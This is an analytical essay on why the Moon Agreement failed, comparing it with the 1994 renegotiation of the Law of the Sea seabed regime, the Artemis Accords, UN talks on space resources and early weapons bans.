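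Ronald Stowe, a space lawyer speaking for himself, argued that talks on a regime would happen with or without the United States. He recommended ratifying the agreement with a list of American interpretations, so that the country could help shape the regime without having to accept everything the talks produced.

Much of this dispute was about politics more than law. If the United States could reject a bad regime and carry on mining without much trouble, the company in the earlier example could disregard the 60 per cent levy and invest at once. But the levy would be a real risk if refusal led to years of diplomatic conflict. Neither side could prove its forecast, because the State Department estimated that the conference was 15 to 30 years away.

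To find out sooner, Ratiner proposed that the United States refuse to sign until COPUOS had negotiated a protocol defining the common heritage as free access, first come, first served. When the chairman, Adlai Stevenson, asked whether this could succeed, Ratiner said that it probably could not, but that the Senate would then be glad it had not approved the agreement. He added that the best course for business would be to "kill this treaty dead".

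### Weighing the explanations

President Carter never signed the Moon Agreement or sent it to the Senate, so the Senate never voted on it, although Wikipedia's *L5 Society* refers to its defeat there in 1980. By March 1982, under President Reagan, officials were calling it a "dead issue", according to an article from that month on the National Space Society's website.

The L5 Society's campaign probably helped delay a decision until after the election of November 1980. The administration's review was a response to criticism of the agreement, and the society was among the loudest critics. L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980) claimed all the credit for the postponement, but Ratiner's own office wrote the report. American lobbying also cannot explain why the Soviet Union stayed out.

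Reagan's victory ended the agreement's chances in the United States, but it was already in trouble. Leading senators of both parties had doubts months before the election, so a re-elected Carter might have signed it and still failed to win the two-thirds Senate vote he needed.

The Moon Agreement put states off because it committed its parties to a negotiation that might turn a vague promise to benefit all countries into payments. The vague wording alone was not enough to deter them, since the Outer Space Treaty's promise is just as vague, but that treaty did not require such a negotiation.

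Fear of redistribution better explains why American attitudes changed. The United States proposed the common heritage principle in 1972, when it had little agreed meaning. By 1979, negotiators at the seabed talks had attached detailed obligations to it, and American mining companies knew what those might cost. The Soviet Union had no private miners to protect, but it too objected to an international authority over its activities.

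This fear does not explain why most countries that expected to receive a share also stayed out. Argentina first proposed applying the common heritage principle to the Moon, and Brazil helped keep the idea under discussion, yet neither has signed the agreement. Nor have most other developing countries, although ratifying would have required almost nothing of them. The most likely reason is that there were no benefits to share and no prospect of binding the only countries that could produce any.

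Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, described his attitude to the agreement as "massive indifference". NASA thought that a first test of the technology for using space resources might be possible between 2000 and 2010, and that the effort would probably cost at least as much as Apollo. Frosch knew the argument that states should make rules before anyone has a personal interest in them, which is close to the veil theory, but he objected that the negotiators were acting before anyone understood what they were talking about.

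The agreement also offered a major power little beyond the Outer Space Treaty, which had already banned territorial claims and military bases on the Moon. It would have provided more information about Soviet missions and clearer rules on interference and rescue. These were useful but hardly urgent, since neither superpower had plans to send people back. In the inequality used earlier for orbital bombs, the extra restraint on a rival was small, and what the power itself would give up was unknown.

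The major powers rejected the Moon Agreement because it offered them modest benefits and they feared obligations whose burden they would learn only later. Either reason alone might not have been enough, since states often accept a treaty they barely need if it is harmless, and they may accept a burdensome one if it solves a pressing problem. The lobbying and the election help explain when the United States turned the agreement down, but the Soviet Union also found the bargain unattractive.

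### Mining under agreed rules

Defenders of the agreement say opponents misread it. It does not forbid mining or private companies, and Article 6 expressly lets states use lunar minerals to support scientific missions. Defenders read the agreement as permitting mining and obliging its parties to agree on how to regulate it.

*The Artemis Accords*, a 2020 essay in The Space Review, accepts that the Moon Agreement is incomplete and proposes to finish it. The Space Treaty Project, an advocacy group, has drafted a ten-paragraph implementation agreement for states to adopt at the same time as the Moon Agreement. Governments would recognise private rights to use lunar resources and locations. In return, companies would have to keep their activities peaceful, publish information about them, protect the environment and historic landing sites, and share technology. If the parties could not agree on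 terms, the owner would have to license the technology at market value.

This would answer Schmitt's question about who may exclude whom. But the draft leaves the sharing of money to a future process because governments are deadlocked on it. An investor would still not know how much of its revenue it could keep, which was the main worry in 1980. No major space power has taken up the proposal, and the United States rejected the Moon Agreement by executive order in April 2020.

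Saudi Arabia has since become the only state to leave the agreement. Its withdrawal took effect in January 2024 and reduced the number of parties from 18 to 17. The Saudi government had given notice about six months after signing the Artemis Accords, so the two decisions may well be connected, but it does not appear to have explained its withdrawal in public. Signing the Accords did not oblige it to leave, since most of the remaining parties have also signed them.

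## Deep-sea mining: the same principle renegotiated

The seabed talks that Leigh Ratiner cited as a warning against the Moon Agreement led to the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which applied the common heritage principle to minerals on the deep ocean floor. As on the Moon, nobody could yet mine them at a profit. Most industrialised countries did not join. In 1994 governments kept the principle but replaced most of the mining terms, and nearly all of those countries then joined. The case is the nearest thing to a controlled test of why the Moon Agreement failed, although the two treaties also differed in other ways.

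The minerals that attracted the most interest were nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, which occur in potato-sized nodules on the seabed. Many of these nodules lie several kilometres down and outside any country's jurisdiction. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, called for an international regime for this part of the seabed in 1967. The General Assembly declared the area the common heritage of mankind in 1970, and a conference negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea between 1973 and 1982.

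### What Part XI required in 1982

Part XI of the United Nations convention sets the rules for the international seabed. On paper they were stricter than Article 11 of the Moon Agreement, which left the mining regime for later. Article 137 of the convention gives all rights in seabed resources to "mankind as a whole". A new organisation, the International Seabed Authority, acts on mankind's behalf, and nobody can acquire rights to the minerals except under its rules. Article 140 requires the Authority to share the financial benefits equitably.

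The Authority would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private company that wanted to mine would have had to go through these steps:

1. It finds a member state to sponsor it and proposes an area large enough for two mines.
2. The Authority reserves half of the area for the Enterprise or for developing countries.
3. The company pays $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year from the start of its contract. Once it is producing, it pays a charge on its output or a mixture of that and a share of its profits.
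4. It promises to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on commercial terms if the Enterprise cannot buy the equivalent elsewhere.
5. It obtains a production authorisation before it starts commercial mining.

The last step protected countries with mines on land. Under Part XI's *Section 3. Development of Resources of the Area*, the Authority had to refuse an authorisation that would take total output above a ceiling. The ceiling equalled five years' growth in world nickel consumption before seabed mining began, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that. If consumption rose by 30,000 tonnes a year (an invented figure), the ceiling in the fifth year of mining would be 150,000 + 0.6 × 150,000 = 240,000 tonnes. A company that applied after others had taken up that amount would have to wait, even if it had spent years exploring its site.

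Governments had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts, roughly in proportion to their contributions to the UN budget. The United States paid a quarter of that budget at the time, so it would have been the largest backer of a competitor to its own companies.

These terms could also change. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the whole system. If it did not agree within five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments that would eventually bind every party, including those that had voted against.

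The United States was one of four countries that voted against the convention in April 1982, when 130 voted for it and 17 abstained. President Reagan said the seabed provisions were "contrary to the interests and principles of industrialized nations", as quoted in *Governing the Global Commons*, Zecevic's 2017 master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Britain and West Germany also refused to sign. France, Japan and the Soviet Union signed but did not ratify.

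### What changed in 1994

The UN Secretary-General opened informal talks on Part XI in 1990. By then commercial mining looked much further away than it had in the 1970s, and many governments had turned towards free markets. The talks became more urgent in November 1993, when the convention received its sixtieth ratification, which meant it would enter into force a year later. According to Zecevic, all but one of the sixty ratifications came from developing countries. These countries could bring the treaty into force but lacked the money and technology to make its mining system work.

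The result was the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*. Despite its title, it overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict and lists many Part XI provisions that "shall not apply".

| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Governments finance its first mine | Governments owe it nothing; it starts through joint ventures and has the same obligations as other miners |
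| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise on request, with a similar duty towards developing countries | Buyers use the open market or joint ventures; the Authority can ask miners and their governments to help |
| Production | Ceiling based on nickel consumption | No ceiling; ordinary trade rules apply, including limits on subsidies |
| Voting in the 36-member Council | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds, unless a majority in any one group of states objects |
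| Review | A conference can eventually impose changes on a minority | No such conference; amendments need the Council's approval |
| Payments | $1 million a year from the start of the contract, plus charges set out in detail | Rates similar to those for mining on land; the annual fee begins with production |

The new voting rules gave industrialised countries the control they had lacked. Four Council seats go to large consumers of the minerals and four to the largest investors in seabed mining, and each group votes as a separate chamber. Three countries in either chamber can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support. One consumer seat is reserved for the United States, if it ever joins, because it had the largest economy when the convention entered into force.

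It also became hard for the Council to reject a mining project. When the Authority's expert commission recommends a project, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the project goes ahead.

Two other changes dealt with the uncertainty that had worried investors in lunar mining. The Authority can revise its payment system, but a revision applies to an existing contract only if the miner agrees. Any state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can demand that the Council finish the mining regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider the company's application and "provisionally approve" it under the convention's general principles. Governments disagree about whether this wording requires the Council to approve the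 application. The Moon Agreement has no such deadline or fallback.

The preamble of the 1994 Agreement reaffirms that the seabed and its resources are the common heritage of mankind. The Authority still controls access, reserves sites for developing countries and must share the benefits. But developing countries gave up most of the provisions that would have brought them money or technology. Mexico, the third state to ratify the original convention, told the General Assembly it was satisfied with the outcome, according to the United Nations record of the debate. The Assembly adopted the agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none. The United Nations text lists seven abstentions, including Russia and several Latin American countries.

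### Who joined afterwards

The convention took almost eleven years to reach sixty ratifications. Germany joined in October 1994, India in 1995, France, China and Japan in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) counted 169 states and the European Union as parties, and the United Nations has since put the total at 172.

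To take full effect, the 1994 Agreement needed the consent of 40 states, including at least seven that had invested early in seabed mining, five of them developed countries. The drafters set this condition so that the new terms would depend on the countries they were meant to attract, and the agreement met it in 1996. Any state that has joined the convention since July 1994 has automatically accepted the agreement. In mid-2025 the United Nations listed 153 parties to the agreement, so about 17 of the convention's early members had never formally consented to the changes.

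The United States has still not joined the convention or the agreement. The Clinton administration signed the agreement in 1994 and sent both to the Senate, but the full Senate has never voted on either. The renegotiation met most of the Reagan administration's objections to the mining rules but did not win over enough senators.

### Zecevic's comparison

Zecevic asked why 168 parties had ratified the Law of the Sea Convention by 2017 but only 17 had ratified the Moon Agreement, although both contain the common heritage principle. She used congruence analysis, in which a researcher derives predictions from rival theories and checks which fits the cases better. She compared realism, which holds that states mainly seek power relative to one another, with liberal institutionalism, which holds that they cooperate when institutions leave them better off. She drew six factors from each theory and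 scored each factor 1 if it could explain the difference in ratifications and 0 if it could not.

| Theory | Factors scored 1 | Factors scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Relative gains; threat to the balance of power; a common threat; control of competition | Participation by the dominant state; whether the issue concerns national security |
| Liberal institutionalism | Absolute gains; transaction costs; demand for a legal framework; demand for information | Membership of earlier treaties; decline of the dominant state |

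Each theory scored four out of six, so the thesis does not favour either. The zero scores are more informative. The United States ratified neither treaty, so its absence cannot explain why one attracted ten times as many members as the other. A general willingness to join space treaties does not explain who ratified the Moon Agreement either, because Zecevic found 37 countries that had joined all four earlier UN space treaties but not that one.

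Zecevic scores two cases on twelve factors, so almost any difference between the treaties in the expected direction earns a point. She acknowledges that her scores are subjective. She also uses some evidence for more than one factor, counting the convention's coastal zones as both a relative and an absolute gain. She describes seabed mining as technically infeasible when she selects her cases but as feasible when she scores the demand for a legal framework.

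A more serious problem is that she mostly treats the convention as one unchanging treaty and discusses the 1994 Agreement only in passing. To show that the convention did not threaten powerful states, she describes the Council's system of chambers, but that system dates from 1994. Her evidence therefore helps explain why these states accepted the revised terms but does little to explain why they refused the original ones.

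### The rest of the package

Seabed mining was only part of a long convention, and the rest settled disputes that governments urgently wanted to resolve. After a 1958 conference failed to agree on how far a country's territorial waters extend, the share of coastal states claiming 12 nautical miles or more rose from 18 to 43 per cent, and some claimed 200. A general move from 3 miles to 12 would have put more than 100 straits under the control of the countries beside them, while the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted their navies to keep moving freely.

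The convention allowed territorial waters of 12 miles but guaranteed passage through straits. It gave coastal states exclusive rights to fish and minerals within 200 miles of their shores, an area that contains about 90 per cent of commercially important fish. Landlocked countries gained rights of access to the sea. Article 309 bans reservations unless the convention expressly allows them, so a government could not ratify the parts it liked and leave out Part XI.

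Negotiators call this a package deal. It lets a state accept a rule it dislikes in exchange for one it values, which is impossible when a treaty covers a single subject. The Moon Agreement added so little to the Outer Space Treaty that states had little to trade.

But the package cannot explain the change in the 1990s. The rules on straits and coastal waters were the same in 1982 and 1994, yet most industrialised countries stayed out under the first set of mining terms and joined under the second. The new mining terms are the most obvious reason, but other things had changed too. The Cold War had ended, delays in mining had made the concessions easier for both sides to make, and countries that had stayed out knew that the convention was about to enter into force without them.

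The package helps explain why governments spent four years repairing the convention when nobody has done the same for the Moon Agreement. It gave the United States less reason to join, because the country could get many of the benefits without joining. In March 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the convention's rules on navigation and claimed a 200-mile economic zone.

Of the nine major space powers outside the Moon Agreement, all but the United States now belong to a convention that makes seabed minerals the common heritage of mankind, so the principle alone cannot explain why those eight stay out. Costly, open-ended terms are a more likely cause, because the same governments refused such terms for the seabed until other states agreed to change them.

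But cost is probably not the whole explanation. By the end of 1994, a much milder regime had replaced the seabed regime that Ratiner had feared as a model for the Moon, yet no major space power reconsidered the Moon Agreement. Zecevic suggests giving it an implementing agreement like the 1994 one. That would remove one reason to stay out, but governments would still need a reason to join.

### The mining code and American permits

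The Authority has issued contracts for exploration, but it had not adopted regulations for commercial mining when it published its 2025 consolidation of the rules. Nauru used the two-year rule in June 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a mining code. A miner still cannot be sure what it will pay under the renegotiated convention, because it is protected against later changes only once it has a contract.

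The Metals Company has since turned to the United States. A 1980 American law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, lets the government license companies to mine in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it, and the company's American subsidiary applied within a week. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) certified the subsidiary's exploration application in 2026, the first such decision since Trump returned to office. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

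The company expects NOAA to decide by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a permit for commercial mining (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Other companies have also applied. One, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., said in June that NOAA had found its application in "substantial compliance" with the requirements (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

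The government is also opening the seabed in its own waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reported that a private company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre.

The two systems conflict in international waters. The Authority claims exclusive jurisdiction over the minerals there, while the United States, which never joined the convention, regards mining as one of the freedoms of the high seas. *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026) criticises the American route for letting companies bypass UN protections. Article 137 bars the convention's parties from recognising rights to minerals acquired outside its rules. The Metals Company could therefore bring up nodules under an American permit but find its title to them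 disputed when it tries to process or sell them in most other countries.

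## The Artemis Accords: non-binding rules tied to a programme

On the Moon, as on the seabed, the United States has used its own law to support mining that a UN treaty would place under international control. But for the Moon, 77 other governments have endorsed much of the American approach by signing the Artemis Accords.

Many states want to take part in Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, and signing the Accords makes them eligible. Signing also requires no vote in parliament and creates no new legal duty, so states have joined quickly. A signatory can gain from working with NASA even if the Accords restrain nobody, so it need not wait for its rivals to join or worry that they will cheat. With orbital bombs, by contrast, a state gained from joining a ban only if the ban restrained a rival.

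### Who owns what a miner digs up

The United States passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act in November 2015, five years before the Accords. The act entitles American citizens to own, use and sell any resource they recover from an asteroid or elsewhere in space, and it disclaims any American sovereignty over celestial bodies. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Luxembourg hoped to attract space companies, so its law covers firms with a registered office there, whoever owns them.

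A national law cannot make other governments recognise a miner's title. In April 2020 President Trump ordered the State Department to seek international support for the private use of space resources. His order stated that the United States does not regard space as a global commons. It called the Moon Agreement neither effective nor necessary, and told the secretary of state to object to any attempt to treat the agreement as customary international law (rules that bind states through general practice, even without a treaty). NASA announced the Accords the following month.

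### What the Accords contain

The Accords have 13 sections, which SpaceRef's *The Artemis Accords Principles For Cooperation In The Exploration And Use* (2020) reproduces in full. They apply to civil space agencies' work on the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, in orbit around the Moon and Mars, and in transit between them. The preamble affirms the Outer Space Treaty and three later UN space treaties but does not mention the Moon Agreement.

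| Section | What the signatories undertake |
|---|---|
| 3 | To cooperate only for peaceful purposes |
| 4 and 8 | To be open about their plans and share scientific data; companies need not share data unless they are working for a signatory |
| 5 | To make reasonable efforts to use common technical standards |
| 6 | To make all reasonable efforts to help people in distress |
| 7 | To decide which of them registers a shared spacecraft |
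| 9 | To preserve historic landing sites and equipment |
| 10 | To extract resources in compliance with the Outer Space Treaty and report doing so |
| 11 | To avoid harmful interference, partly by using safety zones |
| 12 | To plan for the disposal of spacecraft and limit debris |

The most disputed sentence is in Section 10, where the signatories affirm that extracting resources is not "inherently" national appropriation, which Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids. They therefore agree that mining can be lawful, but the word "inherently" leaves open the possibility that a particular mine would break the treaty. The section does not explain how to tell when one would, and it does not mention sharing profits.

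Section 11 introduces safety zones, an idea that does not appear in the Outer Space Treaty. The practical need is real. The Moon has no air to slow down the dust and grit that a lander's exhaust throws up, so a landing can damage equipment a long way off. A zone works as follows:

1. A signatory identifies the area in which its normal operations, or an accident, could reasonably cause harmful interference.
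2. It sets the size of the zone on scientific and engineering grounds.
3. It notifies the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General, and explains the basis for the zone to any signatory that asks.
4. Other signatories give notice and coordinate with it before they operate inside the zone.
5. It changes the zone as the work changes and ends it when the work stops.

In 1980, Harrison Schmitt asked what would stop a rival from setting up next to a lunar mine. Safety zones only partly solve this problem. The rival should give notice and coordinate, but it may still enter the zone, because the signatories also promise to respect free access to all areas. The miner gets no claim to ore it has not yet dug up. A country that has not signed, such as China, owes the miner only the due regard and consultation that the Outer Space Treaty requires.

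Critics worry more that the zones will keep others out. In their introductory note, *The Artemis Accords*, Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy (2023) point out that the law of the sea limits safety zones around offshore installations to 500 metres. The Accords set no maximum size, and a zone can last as long as the operation does. This could matter near the lunar south pole, where the ridges that are sunlit for most of the year are small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of these ridges is 4 kilometres long and the first state to arrive declares a zone with a radius of 1.5 kilometres around its midpoint. The zone would cover three-quarters of the ridge's length, even though nobody had claimed to own any of it.

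### One text, signed state by state

NASA and the State Department consulted several governments on a draft of the Accords. Every state signs the same text, so a government that joins now cannot negotiate the wording. Like the Accords, most of the joint commitments governments have made on AI are non-binding.

Section 1 describes the Accords as a political commitment, and Section 13 says they are not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which requires states to register their treaties. But under Section 2, agencies are expected to refer to the Accords in their agreements for particular missions, which can be binding. NASA could also drop a partner that ignored the principles. This gives the Accords some force over countries that depend on the programme, but very little over the United States, which runs it.

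Signing the Accords is only loosely tied to access to the Artemis programme. Most signatories have no agreed role in a lunar mission, and a small country that signs gets little more than the chance to be considered for one. A large contributor could take part without signing. Germany helped to build NASA's Orion crew capsule through the European Space Agency for years before it signed.

Signatures from countries with no lunar plans are still useful to NASA. *Signatories of the U.S.-Led Artemis Accords Meet in Person* (2023), a note in a law journal, quotes an agency spokesperson as saying that these countries' support would "strengthen the need for common values" in space. At the signatories' first meeting, in September 2022, a State Department official invited governments to join, saying "sign up, take your seat at the table".

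### From 8 signatories to 78

| Year | New signatories | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 | 9 | United States, Japan, Italy, United Kingdom |
| 2021 | 5 | 14 | South Korea, Brazil |
| 2022 | 9 | 23 | France, Saudi Arabia |
| 2023 | 10 | 33 | India, Germany |
| 2024 | 19 | 52 | Switzerland, Thailand |
| 2025 | 7 | 59 | Norway, Malaysia |
| 2026, to 28 October | 19 | 78 | Turkey, Vietnam |

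Ukraine followed the eight original signatories in November 2020. The pace of signing has varied since then, with no sustained decline. Albania, Croatia, Ivory Coast and San Marino signed in one week of September 2026, bringing the total to 76, according to *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories* (Dooren, 2026). Shaw reported that Vietnam became the 78th signatory on 28 October.

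The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many major space powers have joined. Germany was the 29th signatory, in September 2023, and none of the 49 governments that have signed since is a major space power.

The 12 parties to the Moon Agreement that have also signed the Accords are Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Mexico, Morocco, the Netherlands, Peru, the Philippines, Turkey and Uruguay. They include all five states whose ratifications brought the Moon Agreement into force in 1984. Nine of the 12 signed in 2024 or later, when the Accords already had more than 30 signatories.

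Australia sees no conflict between the Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords, and their texts can be reconciled. Article 11 of the Moon Agreement bars ownership of resources only while they are still in place, so a state can hold both that mining is not appropriation and that an international regime should govern it. The two documents would conflict in practice if such a state licensed a mine before that regime existed.

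### What signing has changed

There is little sign so far that the Accords have changed what states do. Nobody is mining the Moon, so Section 10 has not yet applied to anything, and no signatory appears to have declared a safety zone there. Much of the rest describes what space agencies already did or were already required to do.

The Accords may have contributed to Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from one UN space treaty, the Moon Agreement, and to Malaysia's long-delayed ratification of another, the Outer Space Treaty. Malaysia ratified the treaty in the same month that it signed the Accords. The timing alone cannot prove either connection.

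The United States has also tried to create a precedent for selling lunar material. In December 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, at prices between $1 and $15,000. One of them, the Japanese company ispace, later received a permit under Japan's space resources law, but its landers crashed in 2023 and 2025 before it could collect anything. A completed sale would have been a small example of a government recognising a company's ownership of material it had dug up on the Moon. However, the contracts and the permit rested on national law and did not need the Accords.

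### The argument over Article II

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to appropriate space, whether by use or in any other way, but it does not mention resources. The United States reads the ban as covering places, not the things people remove from them. In a 2023 submission to COPUOS, which Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy quote, it argued that Article I permits such removal because that article makes space free for all states to explore and use. American negotiators wrote the same distinction into the Moon Agreement with the words "in place".

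Supporters often compare mining with fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. Past practice also gives their position some support, because the United States and the Soviet Union both kept the lunar rock they brought home, and other governments did not treat this as a claim to territory.

But those missions were mainly scientific and the amounts were tiny. Fish also reproduce, whereas a deposit of lunar ice would not refill within any useful time. A company that removed all of it would have taken most of the site's value, which looks more like appropriation by use. Some critics distinguish use from commercial exploitation, and point out that Article I says the use of space should benefit all countries. Others object that a government with no sovereignty over the Moon cannot grant rights there on its own. That objection is weaker, because governments license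 fishing boats on the high seas without owning the sea.

The wording supports both readings, so the behaviour of states may decide between them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice can establish what a treaty means if it shows that the parties agree. The Outer Space Treaty had 118 parties at the end of 2025, and at least 40 of them have not endorsed the American reading by signing the Accords. These include China and Russia, which have objected to how the United States is promoting it. The Accords therefore cannot settle the question, although each new signature makes the American reading look more normal.

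### Rules before practice, or practice before rules

The legal scholar Rossana Deplano took a more favourable view in 2021, arguing that the Accords add little to the substance of space law but change how states make it. The UN treaties set rules in advance, whereas the Accords follow what she calls adaptive governance. States start with broad principles, gain experience, take that experience to international talks and then adjust their practice to the results.

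She finds this cycle in the text of the Accords. The signatories intend to use their experience with mining, safety zones and historic sites to help develop wider rules, including at COPUOS. They also promise to adjust how they use safety zones after consulting one another and other countries. Deplano compares this approach with the Building Blocks, recommendations that an independent group of governments, companies and academics completed at The Hague in 2019. The Building Blocks had already proposed safety zones and a gradual approach to rules on mining.

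Adaptive governance would avoid one of the Moon Agreement's main faults. Robert Frosch, the head of NASA in 1980, complained that diplomats were writing rules for an industry nobody understood. Under the Accords, detailed rules can wait until engineers know how far dust travels and how much room a mine needs.

But if states wait until the facts are known, some will have mines to protect and others will not, and each will know which rules would favour it. Deplano acknowledges that the approach favours spacefaring countries and could widen the gap between rich and poor ones. She also considers it a serious flaw that the Accords have no provision for sharing benefits, no institution to review them and no way to settle disputes.

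Other lawyers see the Accords as an attempt to rewrite Article II outside the United Nations. In 2020 Aaron Boley and Michael Byers warned in *Science* that the American interpretation would prevail if many countries accepted it, and urged governments to object. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy think the Accords could either help space law develop or split it into competing versions.

The two accounts are compatible, because a gradual process can still favour whoever writes the first version and gains the first experience. The process is adaptive in more than name only if the United States and its partners would change their practice when outsiders objected, which they have not yet had to do.

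### Why China and Russia stay out

China has little reason to sign. Since 2011 American law has generally barred NASA from working with China, so signing would not give it access to Artemis. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy conclude that the law prevents China from joining at all. Even if it could sign, China would be endorsing a text its main rival wrote.

Russia, by contrast, was already NASA's partner on the International Space Station. In 2020 Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, called the American plans "too U.S.-centric" and compared them to the invasion of Iraq by a "coalition of the willing". At a COPUOS meeting in March 2022, Russia objected to national laws on mining and to zones around mining sites, and warned that unilateral interpretations would fragment space law. China told the same meeting that rules on resources should come from the UN.

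Neither government has ruled out using lunar resources. China plans to test lunar soil as a building material on its Chang'e 8 mission. The dispute is therefore at least as much about who makes the rules as about whether mining is lawful.

In March 2021 China and Russia agreed to build the International Lunar Research Station. They hope to have a basic version working near the Moon's south pole by about 2035. Around a dozen countries have joined, including Egypt, South Africa, Pakistan, Venezuela and Kazakhstan. The last three are also parties to the Moon Agreement and have not signed the Accords.

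Thailand, Senegal and Serbia all joined the Chinese and Russian project and later signed the Accords, Thailand in December 2024, Senegal in July 2025 and Serbia in July 2026. The Accords do not require exclusive loyalty, and a country with no lunar programme of its own can sensibly keep both offers open. The Accords grow partly because joining requires little, but for the same reason a signature does not commit a government to the American side.

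### The UN working group

The Legal Subcommittee of COPUOS set up a working group on space resources in June 2021, after eight member states proposed it. The United States takes part but told the subcommittee in March 2022 that it saw "neither a need nor a practical basis" for a comprehensive international regime. The group is instead writing non-binding principles.

The United Nations' official first draft, *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, reached member states in March 2025. That July, *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, separated the ideas that seemed to have general support from those that did not. The supported part still contained many square brackets marking disputed words.

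| Subject | Artemis Accords | Generally supported part of the July 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and Article II | Extraction is not inherently appropriation | States are free to conduct resource activities but must not appropriate any area |
| Protecting a site | Safety zones, with notice and coordination | No intentional harmful interference; consultation on request; no mention of safety zones |
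| Environment | Limits on orbital debris | Limits on debris and contamination; states restore mined areas as far as practicable |
| States that cannot mine | Open scientific data, but no sharing of profits | Due regard for states that may want to mine later, but no duty to share profits |
| Companies | Covered when acting for a signatory | States must authorise and supervise all companies |

One member also proposed a special international body to ensure compliance, and another text called for ways to share benefits fairly under UN auspices. The group had not discussed either in detail.

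A clause on extraction has been among the hardest to agree on. According to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), the October 2025 draft still listed a sentence almost identical to the one in Section 10 of the Accords as a proposal without common understanding. Some of the bracketed wording would have made it subject to the principles that forbid appropriation.

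In September 2026 the group published its latest text, a consolidated draft by Steven Freeland, the chair. Ünüvar (2026) reports in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* that the draft selects, combines or removes many of the earlier alternatives, though governments can still change it. The group held the first of up to six extra meetings on 24 September and hopes to reach consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The subcommittee next meets in April 2027.

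Because COPUOS works by consensus, the United States, China and Russia can each block the principles. If all three accepted a sentence like the one in Section 10, their agreement would be much stronger evidence of what Article II means than more signatures on the Accords, even though the principles would not be binding. If the principles omit such a sentence, governments can adopt them and still disagree about whether a mine is lawful.

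## What happens to early bans when the technology arrives

The Artemis Accords leave the detailed rules on mining until states have some experience of it. The Outer Space Treaty set its limits before states had that experience, when they gave up little by accepting them, so states have to decide whether to keep those limits as the technology improves.

In the inequality used earlier for orbital bombs, a state has reason to accept a ban when p × b > c. Improving the weapon raises c, because the state gives up more by forgoing it, but also raises b, because the weapon would do more harm in a rival's hands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 1, b is 4 and p is 0.5 when a state signs. The ban is worth 2 to the state, which gives up 1. If the weapon improves until c is 10 and b is 12, and p stays the same, the ban is worth 6 and the state gives up 10. The state should then keep the ban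 only if p is above 0.83. A ban therefore has to restrain rivals much more reliably once the weapon becomes useful.

A government that no longer likes a ban can violate it, withdraw from it or reinterpret it. It can also build something that serves the same purpose but that the ban doesn't cover. This is often the easiest option because nobody can accuse the government of a breach.

### Explosive bullets and poison gas

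In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded when it hit a hard surface, intended to blow up ammunition wagons. A version from 1867 also exploded in soft targets, including people. Russia offered to give it up if others did the same, and called a conference in St Petersburg in 1868. Nineteen states renounced explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, but only in "war among themselves" (quoted in Finabel, 2026). Britain had insisted on that limit, which left it free to use the bullets in colonial wars.

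Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, review attempts to limit weapons since ancient times and find that states have followed the purpose of the ban on exploding projectiles under 400 grams rather than its exact terms. Armies now regularly use tracer rounds, small grenades and exploding bullets for destroying equipment, all of which can weigh less than the limit, but they do not commonly use bullets meant to explode inside a person.

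In the 1890s a British factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making bullets that expanded on impact. They caused wounds similar to those from exploding bullets but did not explode, so the 1868 declaration did not cover them. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned them over British objections. Supporters of the new ban pointed out that Britain had already approved much the same language in 1868. Some also expected the ban to hurt Britain more than anyone else. Britain accepted the ban in 1907.

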